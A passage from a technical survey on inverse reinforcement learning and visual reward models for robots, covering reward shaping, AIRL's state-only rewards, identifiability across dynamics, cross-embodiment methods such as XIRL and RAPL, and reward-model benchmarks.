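If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the added terms contribute only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The returns of all rollouts from the same starting state then change by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

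This makes shaping harmless for the robot that gave the demonstrations, but it also means that those demonstrations can't show how much shaping the learned reward contains.

### Two robots with swapped actions

A robot starts in state A and can choose "left" or "right". For robot 1, "left" leads to the goal G, where it earns a reward of 1 on leaving, and "right" leads to B, where it earns nothing. The episode ends after either state. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose an IRL algorithm learns a reward for each state-action pair, and this reward includes shaping with a potential of 2 at G and 0 elsewhere.

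| State and action | True reward | Learned reward | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 1.8 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 |
| G, leaving | 1 | −1 | 1 + 0 − 2 |
| B, leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 |

Under the learned reward, robot 1 earns 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9 for going left and 0 for going right. The true reward gives the same two totals, so the learned reward perfectly explains robot 1's behaviour.

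Robot 2 has the two actions swapped, so "left" takes it to B and "right" takes it to G. Under the learned reward, left earns 1.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.8, while right earns 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Robot 2's learning algorithm therefore correctly chooses left, and the robot ends in B. Its true return is 0, whereas going right would have given 0.9.

The error arises because the learned reward assigns the value of arriving at G to the action "left". Robot 2 receives the 1.8 for that action without reaching G, and never incurs the later loss that would offset it. A reward function that took the actual next state as input and gave 1.8 for any arrival at G would have led robot 2 in the correct direction.

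A reward of 1 for being in G and 0 for everything else also avoids the error. Robot 1 then earns 0.9 by going left, and robot 2 earns 0.9 by going right. Any reward that depends only on the state and explains why robot 1 prefers left must be higher in G than in B, so robot 2 also goes to G when it optimises that reward.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues built an IRL method around this idea. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while the policy learns to behave in ways that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

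$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

and the learned function $f$ serves as the reward.

If $f$ can be any function of state and action, successful training makes it equal to the expert's advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's average behaviour in that state. In the two-robot example, ignoring the expert's randomness, the advantage at A is 0 for left and −0.9 for right, and at G and B it is 0. A robot trained on this reward learns to go left regardless of where left leads, so the reward reproduces the expert's policy and transfers no better than that policy does.

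AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $h$ can absorb the shaping, so the engineer keeps only $g$ for the next robot. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results and the true reward depends only on the state.

They call a learned reward $r'$ disentangled with respect to the true reward $r$ and a set of dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under all of those dynamics:

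$$\pi^*_{r',T} = \pi^*_{r,T} \quad \text{for every } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a reward learned from one robot is disentangled for all dynamics. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, the learned reward must produce the optimal policy for the first robot, and that robot's dynamics must be decomposable. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either in one step from the same state. Dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect every pair of states.

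The proof rules out shaping. If the learned reward ignores the action, the shaping term must be the same for every action, so the potential must be equal at all the states the robot could reach next from a given state. If these equalities link all states, the potential is the same everywhere and adds only a constant to the reward.

A two-legged robot that can only alternate its feet breaks the condition, because no state leads to both a left-foot step and a right-foot step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learned reward could add 0.9 for every left-foot step and subtract 1 for every right-foot step. For this robot, the discounted penalty for each right-foot step cancels the bonus for the left-foot step before it, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. But a second robot that can hop would gain an extra 0.9 at every step by hopping on its left foot.

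The condition is too weak when actions have random results. If every action gives the same 75% chance of one state and 25% chance of another, the two states are linked, but the expert's choices don't affect which one occurs, so we can't infer from them which state is better.

Fu and colleagues also argue the converse, that a reward has to be state-only to work under all dynamics. A reward that depends on state and action fails this test because, for some robot, all the actions in a state lead to the same place, and preferring one of them there is a mistake. This argument need not apply to a reward that also receives the next state, because shaping computed from the actual next state cancels for every robot.

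Real robot rewards often break the state-only assumption because they include a torque penalty, which depends on the action. Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance on the original robot. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with an unrestricted one.

### The disabled-ant experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, which still produced optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. The version that also used actions learned a shaped reward, and the policy trained on it under the new probabilities was only marginally better than random. In a maze whose opening moved from the left to the right between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that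 consistently reached the goal. The rewards that used actions encouraged the old route, which a wall now blocked.

In their hardest test, the researchers changed the robot's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" first demonstrated running forwards with its body turned sideways. They then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on the reward learned from the demonstrations. The disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that does not appear in the demonstrations.

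Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with their own method, *f-IRL*, which adjusts a state-only reward until the policy trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert does. They also tested the older maximum-entropy IRL.

| What the disabled ant used | Score under the true reward | Who ran the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from the intact ant (GAIL) | −58.8 | Fu and colleagues |
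| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method (GAN-GCL) | −43.4 | Fu and colleagues |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues |
| State-only reward from f-IRL | 141.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| State-only reward from maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | Ni and colleagues |
| True reward | 315.5 | Fu and colleagues |

The results support the state-only idea, since three methods produced rewards that made the disabled ant crawl forwards, while the copied policy failed to move it forwards. However, the learned rewards scored less than half as much as the true reward. The best single run of f-IRL, with up to 50 demonstrations, reached 232.5. GAN-GCL's failure shows that a state-only form isn't enough by itself. Fu and colleagues report that the method struggled to learn a good reward even for the original robot.

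Ni and colleagues could not reproduce AIRL's result on the disabled ant, so they copied the score of 130.3 from the earlier paper. For GAIL, they mistakenly copied the maze score of −29.9. On the standard intact ant, their version of AIRL achieved practically none of the expert's return, even after extensive tuning. It used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the original, which may explain the failure. AIRL's theoretical guarantee depends on successful training, which may not happen in practice.

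### Why demonstrations from one robot cannot guarantee transfer

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes another change to the reward that, like shaping, demonstrations do not reveal. This change, called $S'$-redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's individual outcomes but keeps their average the same under the demonstrator's dynamics. Rewards for outcomes that never occur under those dynamics can change without limit. In the two-robot example, "left" never takes robot 1 from A to B, so a learned reward could assign 100 to that transition and still explain every demonstration. Robot 2 would receive the 100 each time it went the wrong way.

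The problem remains even if both robots can experience the same outcomes. Suppose "left" takes robot 1 to G 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time. A learned reward could add 100 for reaching G by going left and subtract 900 for reaching B that way without changing robot 1's average reward, because 90 − 90 = 0. For a second robot with chances of 89% and 11%, the average change is 89 − 99 = −10. That far outweighs the true reward of 1, so this robot would avoid the action it should take. Larger adjustments would cause the same error with an even smaller difference between the robots.

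Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the second robot's dynamics differ at all, even slightly and in a single state, no standard inverse reinforcement learning method can guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policy for that robot. This holds whether the method assumes that the expert acts optimally, that it chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, or that it maximises a combination of reward and randomness. Some pairs of rewards that both fit the demonstrations are as far apart for the second robot as a reward and its negative.

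Changing the discount factor has the same effect, and an engineer might well change it for a robot that sends commands at a different rate. Suppose the potential at G were −10 instead of 2. The learned reward would then be −9 for going left at A and 11 for leaving G. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, as it should be. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth −9 + 0.8 × 11 = −0.2, so even robot 1 would go right.

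Skalse and Abate also prove that IRL can fail even when the robot stays the same. An IRL algorithm needs a model of the demonstrator's dynamics, and if that model is even slightly wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, in the same way.

These theorems don't contradict the successes with the ant, because they allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state, with values of any size. The positive results add assumptions:

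- Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and they restrict the learned reward to the same form. Neither the 1.8 for "left" nor the 100 for an impossible transition fits that form.
- Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to similar dynamics. They assume that the reward depends only on state and action and has bounded values, and they accept some loss of performance. Additions of 100 and −900 that depend on the outcome are then impossible.
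- Other results use demonstrations under two or more sets of dynamics.

Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the form of the reward can remove the impossibility. They warn that this works only if the true reward has that form, which can't be confirmed from the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations from two experts

Demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can reveal shaping in a reward learned from only one of them. If robot 2 also gives demonstrations, it goes right at A to reach G. Under the learned reward of 1.8 for "left", it would go left instead, so the algorithm can reject that reward.

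Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which two experts are enough to determine a reward over states and actions up to a constant. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate it, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $P^0$ and $P^1$ are the two robots' transition probabilities, written as matrices with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. The matrix $E$ has the same shape and marks the current state. Multiplying $E - \gamma P^0$ by a vector of potentials, one per state, gives a change in reward that the first robot's demonstrations can't reveal, and $E - \gamma P^1$ does the same for the second robot. Each of these two products can produce $|\mathcal{S}|$ independent changes. Both can produce the change that adds a constant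 to every reward, so the two matrices placed side by side have rank at most $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. If the rank equals $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, adding a constant is the only change that neither robot's demonstrations can reveal.

This condition assumes that the algorithm has each expert's exact policy. With a finite number of demonstrations, it can only find a reward for which the experts look nearly optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the guarantee then fails. Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1. The first expert moves to state 0 with a 75% chance whatever action it takes. The second expert moves to state 0 with a 25% chance, except that one action in state 0 raises the chance by a tiny amount $\beta$.

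Suppose the algorithm returns the exact opposite of the true reward, giving −1 in state 1. The first expert is still optimal because its actions don't affect how much reward it collects, and the second is nearly optimal because its actions have little effect. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, yet the learned reward has the wrong sign. The error matters for a third robot, which can choose whether to stay in state 1 or leave it. With the paper's discount of 0.9 and its standard reward for randomness, a policy trained on the true reward leaves state 1 about 34% of the time, and one trained on the learned reward leaves about 64%.

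Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each robot's undetectable changes form a flat subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. If two planes cross at a wide angle, a point close to both must be close to the line where they meet. If they cross at a very narrow angle, a point can be close to both planes and far from that line. The rank condition requires only that the angle is not zero. Their theorem bounds the loss of true performance under any dynamics by

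$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how far the experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward, $\theta_2$ is the relevant angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse.

They tested the idea in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the experts' dynamics differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind. It also transferred better to a windless grid where the actions' directions were swapped, much as they are for robot 2.

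The bound is too loose for practical use. One of its factors grows exponentially with the planning horizon when randomness is measured in the usual way. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a weight of 1 on randomness, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case.

A further limitation, which matters more for robots, is that these theorems give both experts the same states and actions and change only the transition probabilities. They apply to an arm with a worn joint or a heavier gripper, but they apply to a pair of arms with six and seven joints only if an engineer can describe both in common terms, such as displacements of the gripper. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) has since extended the basic identifiability results from finite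 lists of states and actions to continuous ones, which physical robots have.

### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate

Demonstrations are hard to collect, but changing an object's mass or friction can be easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed an algorithm that chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. It first cycles through the available dynamics until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that should be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

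They prove that after the initial cycling, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. For a robot outside the available set, an additional error can remain. If its best policy depends on a part of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveals, more demonstrations under those dynamics won't remove that error.

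Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of training dynamics. These sets differed from one another either evenly or unevenly, with some near-duplicates and some outliers. The table shows the worst loss on 1,000 new sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Loss × 100, evenly varied dynamics | Loss × 100, unevenly varied dynamics |
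|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, cycling first and then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the policy from several dynamics (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one set of dynamics (behavioural cloning) | 15.05 | 20.01 |

These results are clear evidence against assuming that an inferred reward must transfer better than a policy. Inferring a reward beat copying a policy when the demonstrations covered several dynamics, but with only one set of dynamics, behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions, did better than IRL. Another copying method, GAIL, did worse than both, so copying isn't reliably better either. The learned rewards here could depend on actions as well as states, so they had no protection against shaping.

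Active choice helps most when the options differ unevenly. In a test with 100 random mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

The method has so far worked only on small problems with a finite number of states, and it assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues suggest extending it with features from a neural network.

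### Which results apply to vision-language reward models

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern rewards inferred by assuming that a demonstrator was optimising something. A VLM reward comes from labelled or ranked videos instead, so neither their impossibility result nor their positive theorems apply to it. No equivalent of the rank condition exists for checking whether a collection of robot videos is varied enough.

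The specific error in the two-robot example can't occur if the model scores only video. Its input doesn't include the command, "left" or "right", so it can't assign a command the value of its usual result. If the video shows a robot ending in B, the model scores it as being in B, whichever command it received.

A reward that ignores actions can still depend on the robot's dynamics. The theorem about state-only rewards also requires the learned reward to give the right policy for the first robot, and a progress score may not do so. A score based on elapsed time measures how soon the expert would finish from each state, which depends on what the expert's body can do.

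Suppose a progress model gives an open drawer a score of 1. It gives a gripped handle 0.45 because the arms in its training videos always went on to pull the drawer open. A second arm can grip the handle but is too weak to pull it, though it can hook the drawer open from the side, which takes ten steps at a score of 0.1 each. If the engineer uses the score itself as the reward at every step, with a discount of 0.9 and a long episode, holding the handle forever earns 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Hooking the drawer open earns about 4.1, even though the score stays at 1 from then on. The second arm's best policy under this reward is therefore to hold the handle without ever opening the drawer.

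With the shaping formula, the engineer can use the same progress score more safely. The engineer rewards success separately and adds only the discounted change in the score, which engineers also do to speed up training. The added terms cancel over the episode for either arm, so errors in the progress score can't change which policy is best. The success reward still has to be correct for both arms.

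The results with several experts suggest a similar precaution in choosing training data. If gripping the handle leads to an open drawer in every video, we can't tell from the videos whether the reward should be for the grip or for the open drawer. Videos of robots that grip the handle but fail to open the drawer, or that open it without gripping the handle, would separate the two. This is only an analogy, because the proofs assume that every robot has the same states, while a camera records arms that look and move differently.

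## Recognising the same task when a different body performs it

Two robot arms that open the same drawer produce different videos. The true reward is 1 for both, but an image-based reward model has to predict that reward from different pixels. This problem would remain even if the arms had identical dynamics, so removing the ambiguity in an inferred reward doesn't solve it.

### What a reward should ignore and what it should keep

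Let $x$ stand for everything in the scene that affects the true reward, and $b$ for everything else about the robot and the camera. The image is then a function $o(x,b)$, and a task reward $R$ that works for every body has to satisfy

$$R\big(o(x,b)\big) = R\big(o(x,b')\big) \quad \text{for all } b, b'.$$

A reward of 0.5 for every image would satisfy this equation too, so $R$ must also change whenever a change in $x$ alters the true reward.

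*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) describes a similar condition for policies, in which a network gives the same encoding to a human image and a robot image of the same object in the same pose. This doesn't work for a policy when people and robots move very differently, because the same encoding leads to the same action. A reward model avoids this problem because the same score is correct for both bodies.

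The table applies the two conditions to a video of an arm opening the middle drawer.

| Change to the video | Should the task score change? |
|---|---|
| The arm is white instead of black | No |
| A hook pulls the handle instead of two fingers | No |
| The arm takes 20 seconds instead of 10 | No, unless the instruction sets a time limit |
| The upper drawer opens instead of the middle one | Yes |
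| The fingers close beside the handle and the drawer stays shut | Yes |
| The drawer opens but the arm cracks the cabinet | Yes, if the designers care about the cabinet |

Current reward models can fail to notice that a robot has moved the wrong object, even when the two objects look quite different. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg there instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but two versions of RoboReward gave 4 and 5.

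Differences in technique are harder to classify. Suppose a person lifts a cup onto a tray, but a robot's gripper is too narrow to hold the cup and can only push it. Pushing the cup onto a rimless tray deserves the full score if the instruction is "put the cup on the tray", but fails if the instruction is "lift the cup". The reward should therefore ignore technique unless the instruction specifies it or it changes the result, for instance by spilling coffee from the cup.

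Differences between bodies also make it hard to give partial credit. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. Halfway through, the person's cup may be empty and the gripper's may hold two pens. Counting the pens in the cup is fair to both but gives the person no credit until the end. A finer score has to assign a value to holding five pens, a state the gripper never reaches. This may partly explain why, in *RoboValue*'s (2026) tests, recognising success carried over to new bodies more readily than tracking progress.

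A safe speed depends on the robot's mass. At one metre per second, an arm with 2 kg of moving mass has 1 joule of kinetic energy, and an arm with 20 kg has 10. A video doesn't show how heavy the arm is, so the task score should ignore speed, and the engineer should limit speed through penalties specific to that robot's body.

### How XIRL matches videos of different bodies

XIRL is the starting point for most later work on learning one visual reward from several bodies. It needs videos of different bodies completing the same task, but no record of their actions and no labels for which frames correspond. A network called an encoder, $\phi$, turns each image into 32 numbers, its embedding. Zakka and colleagues train it with temporal cycle-consistency, which works as follows:

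1. Take two videos, with embeddings $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and pick frame $t$ of the first.
2. Find its approximate match in the second video by averaging that video's embeddings, with much more weight on the close ones:

$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|u_t - v_k\|^2}}{\sum_m e^{-\|u_t - v_m\|^2}}$$

3. Match $\tilde v$ back to the first video in the same way, which gives each frame $k$ a weight $\beta_k$, and compute the average frame number $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$.
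4. Adjust the encoder to reduce $(\mu - t)^2$, so that the round trip ends where it began.

Suppose a fast arm's video has three frames, showing the drawer closed, the handle gripped and the drawer open, and the encoder places them at 0, 3 and 6 on a line. A slower arm's video has six frames, which the encoder places at 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and 6. The fast arm's second frame matches the slow arm's fourth and fifth, and matching those back to the fast arm's video leads to the second frame again, so the error is practically zero despite the difference in pace. An encoder that recorded only the colour of the arm would put all the fast arm's frames at one point. Matching back would then always give an average frame number of 2, which is wrong for the first and third frames.

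However, the loss doesn't force the encoder to discard colour. If one of the 32 numbers records colour and another records progress, colour adds the same amount to every distance between frames of the two videos and cancels out of the weights.

Once training is over, Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the final frames of all the demonstrations to get a goal embedding $g$. The reward for a new image $s$ is its negative squared distance from that goal:

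$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the average starting distance and keeps the rewards in a convenient range. If the encoder has recorded colour separately, every reward for a given robot shifts by the same amount. In episodes of fixed length, this shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes comparisons between robots' scores misleading. For a body absent from the encoder's training data, the shift may vary from frame to frame, and a varying shift can change which policy is best.

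Zakka and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional simulation where a robot sweeps three pieces of debris into a marked zone. Three of the robots were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a round body with two gripping arms. Each robot supplied 1,000 successful demonstrations. The long stick could sweep all three pieces at once, while the gripper took more than twice as long on average. The researchers trained the encoder on three bodies and then trained a policy for the fourth, repeating this with each body left out in turn.

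The new bodies learned the task with XIRL's reward, significantly better than with the other learned rewards in the comparison. In some cases they learned faster than with the true reward, which counted only the debris in the zone at the end of an episode. In this test, XIRL could therefore both score an unfamiliar body and train it, but the test was easy in some respects. The medium stick is between the short and long ones in length, and the scene contained no wrong object to sweep. The policies also received exact positions, so only the reward depended on images.

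XIRL's reward formula has a precursor in *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018), which learned the embedding from demonstrations that included actions. The researchers used rewards learned from simulated arms with three and four links to train an arm with five, and rewards learned from a moving dot to train a four-legged robot to walk around obstacles. For a humanoid, they replaced the body in the image with a dot at its centre of mass, which removed the visual difference. They also had to add a reward for staying upright, because when they only ended the episode after a fall, the humanoid moved close to the side walls to keep its balance instead of heading for the goal.

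### Learning what matters from preferences

Cycle-consistency captures whatever changes in the same order across the demonstrations, which may not include everything the designers care about. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian and colleagues added an off-limits zone to the sweeping world. A reward trained with XIRL's method still gave high scores to robots that pushed an object through the zone, because the object was getting closer to the goal.

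Their alternative is called representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL). A person ranks three videos, and the encoder learns to place the best one closer to the second-best than to the worst. The reward then comes from comparing the robot's video with a preferred demonstration through optimal transport, the cheapest way to pair the frames of one video with those of another:

$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} \mu^*_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)$$

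Here $o^{+}_{t'}$ is a frame of the preferred demonstration, $c$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the weight given to the two frames by the pairing with the smallest total distance. Every frame must receive the same total weight, so pace still has some effect on the reward. If the demonstration spends five of its ten frames reaching the handle and the robot spends eight of ten, three of the robot's frames must pair with frames from a later stage, which lowers the reward.

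RAPL matched the true reward's success rate of about 70% on the simulated Franka arm's pushing task. It used the same 150 rankings as the reward learned directly from rankings, which had failed on this task. With only 25 rankings, RAPL's success rate was about 45%.

Tian and colleagues then used the reward learned from Franka videos to train a Kuka arm, also in simulation. The learned reward's rank correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 videos, was 0.59 for the Franka and 0.47 for the Kuka. Despite the lower correlation, the Kuka succeeded about as often with this reward as with the true one. With the other learned rewards in the comparison, its success rate was near zero.

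A reward learned from the short stick also worked better for the medium stick than for the short stick. The medium stick succeeded at pushing objects together about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick, because the longer body is better suited to the task. A reward for copying the short stick's movements would have limited the medium stick's performance. The results are encouraging for small changes of body, but a computer program supplied all the preferences and the experiments used no physical robot.

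### When the demonstrations include failures

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when some do not. They added random actions to trained policies in the sweeping world and collected 200 training videos per body, divided evenly by how many blocks the robot had delivered. They trained reward models on videos of the short stick, the long stick and the gripper, then used those models to train policies for the medium stick.

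When XIRL learned its reward from successful videos only, the policy consistently delivered all three blocks. When it learned from a mix of successful and failed videos, the policy could not get any block close to the zone. Mattson and colleagues had supplied correct goal images, which rules out a bad goal embedding as the cause. They suggest the likely cause is that cycle-consistency matches the end of a failed video to the end of a successful one, which teaches the encoder that the two are alike. Consistent with this, the learned reward rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt.

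Three methods used human judgements, which were simulated from the true reward. X-RLHF learned a score directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos, including pairs with different bodies. XTriplets learned an embedding from ranked triplets, as RAPL does, but used XIRL's simple distance to the goal. XIRL-Buckets sorted the 600 videos into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group, so it never matched a failure to a much better attempt.

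The table compares each reward's ranking of 400 recorded medium-stick attempts with the policy it produced.

| Reward | Kendall correlation on the medium stick | Medium-stick policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | Delivered all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | Delivered none |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |
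| XTriplets | 0.44 | Poor |

Human feedback recovered much of the lost performance, but no method using mixed videos matched XIRL trained on successes. X-RLHF had the best ranking, but its policy tended to push as many blocks as it could at once and then stop, because the reward for going back for the last block was small. XIRL-Buckets needed less human feedback, about 600 ratings against 5,000 comparisons for X-RLHF.

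The results are also unusually direct evidence that a reward's accuracy on an unfamiliar body doesn't determine how well it trains that body. Mixed-video XIRL ranked the medium stick's attempts better than XIRL-Buckets did, but the policy trained with the mixed-video reward failed completely.

### Redrawing the robot or following the objects

Later methods have tried to remove the difference between bodies before computing the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) redraw each image of the learning robot to look like the expert, using a network trained on random movements by both robots. A second network, trained on expert videos, predicts the next frame. The reward is the log-probability that this second network gives the redrawn frame, so the robot gets more reward when its video continues as an expert's would.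 A slow robot can lose reward even if it does everything else right.

In simulation, Yang and colleagues trained policies for robots of a different colour and for robots with thicker bodies. Without translation, the same reward worked reasonably well after the colour change, but its performance collapsed with the thicker bodies. With translation, the method beat the alternatives on most tasks. It depends heavily on the quality of the redrawing, and a modest loss of quality made training fail completely on a pole-balancing task. The researchers also scored videos of a real arm with a reward learned from simulated experts. The scores followed the true reward well, but the researchers did not train the arm.

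Other researchers leave the robot out of the reward and score only the objects. *GORDON* (2026) describes an early example, GraphIRL, which learns its reward from the objects in a video and their interactions instead of from raw pixels. This approach ignores arm colour and finger count by design, but it will also miss damage to anything it doesn't track.

### Rewards from human video

Object-based rewards are especially attractive for human video, which is far more plentiful than robot video. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, point out that, besides the usual differences in body and viewpoint, recordings from wearable cameras contain no robot commands. Images also cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a task requires, such as how hard fingers squeeze an egg.

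One solution is to reward the robot for reproducing the object's path. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) extracts this path, the object's position and orientation over time, from a single human video and uses it to reward a simulated robot. The robot starts from a pose like the person's but may depart from the person's technique if it doesn't suit the robot's body. The path still preserves some of that technique. If the person lifted a cup, the path includes the cup's height, so a robot that can only push the cup will lose reward even if it delivers the cup to the right place.

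For robot hands with several fingers, developers often add a reward for contact. *HandMimicX* (2026) estimates which parts of the human hand touch the object and maps them to regions of the robot's hand. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), removing the contact reward made training unstable and grasping less successful. The method also worked on another robot hand after retraining. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) instead rewards a robot for moving as a model of human motion predicts. On three hands, this performed about as well as a detailed reward that used privileged information. These results suggest that contact can be part of a shared reward if developers translate it for each hand.

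Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, tested the transfer from people to a robot most directly, by training policies on a physical Franka arm. Their model learns from videos of people doing a task and predicts how points on the relevant objects will move next. If $\Delta p$ is the predicted movement of a point and $\Delta q$ the movement observed in the robot's video, the reward is

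$$r_t = \sum_{\text{points}} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p \cdot \Delta q}{\|\Delta p\|\,\|\Delta q\|},\; 0\right).$$

Each term is 1 if the point moves in the predicted direction and 0 if it moves sideways or backwards. The baseline was Value Implicit Pretraining (VIP), a network trained on large collections of human video. Much like XIRL, VIP scores an image by its distance from a goal image. With each reward, the robot started from a policy trained on ten robot demonstrations and had 100 attempts to improve it. The table gives success rates over three runs, with 20 test trials per run.

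| Policy | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Trained with VIP | 23% | 8% | 22% |
| Trained with the object-motion reward | 77% | 73% | 57% |

VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the arm skipped the first corner, moved straight to the opposite one and stopped. The goal image showed the gripper above the stacked corners, and the policy had learned to reproduce the gripper's position without folding the cloth. In one microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle but still pulled back. VIP gave some reward for this motion, while the object-motion reward gave none because the door had not moved.

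The comparison gives the object-motion reward some advantage, because Verghese and Atkeson trained it separately for each task, while VIP is a general model. VIP also matched it on a simulated cabinet, where training ran for 300,000 steps, compared with about 15,000 on the real arm. But the large difference in results on the real arm, and the specific mistakes behind it, strongly support scoring the object's motion instead of the whole image.

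The object-motion formula ignores how far a point moves in each frame, so opening a door slowly can yield more total reward than opening it quickly. It also doesn't penalise backward motion, so a policy might learn to open the door a little, let it swing back and open it again, though a hundred attempts may be too few for a robot to discover this.

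## How well general reward models judge unfamiliar robots, tasks and scenes

General reward models such as Robometer and RoboReward train on videos of many tasks and robots, in the hope that engineers can use them on a new robot without collecting more data. Four benchmarks from 2026 partly test whether this works by having reward models score recorded attempts with known outcomes. The better models tell success from failure about as well on a changed robot as on the original one. They are worse at tracking which steps are finished, and most can't reliably tell which object the instruction names, whatever robot is in the video.

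### How the benchmarks measure accuracy

Lee and colleagues use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ attempts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

Their scores run from 1 to 5. If a model gives 4, 2 and 5 to attempts that deserve 5, 2 and 3, its errors are 1, 0 and 2, so its mean error is 1. A model that always answered 3 would have a mean error of 1.2 if the correct scores were spread evenly over the scale.

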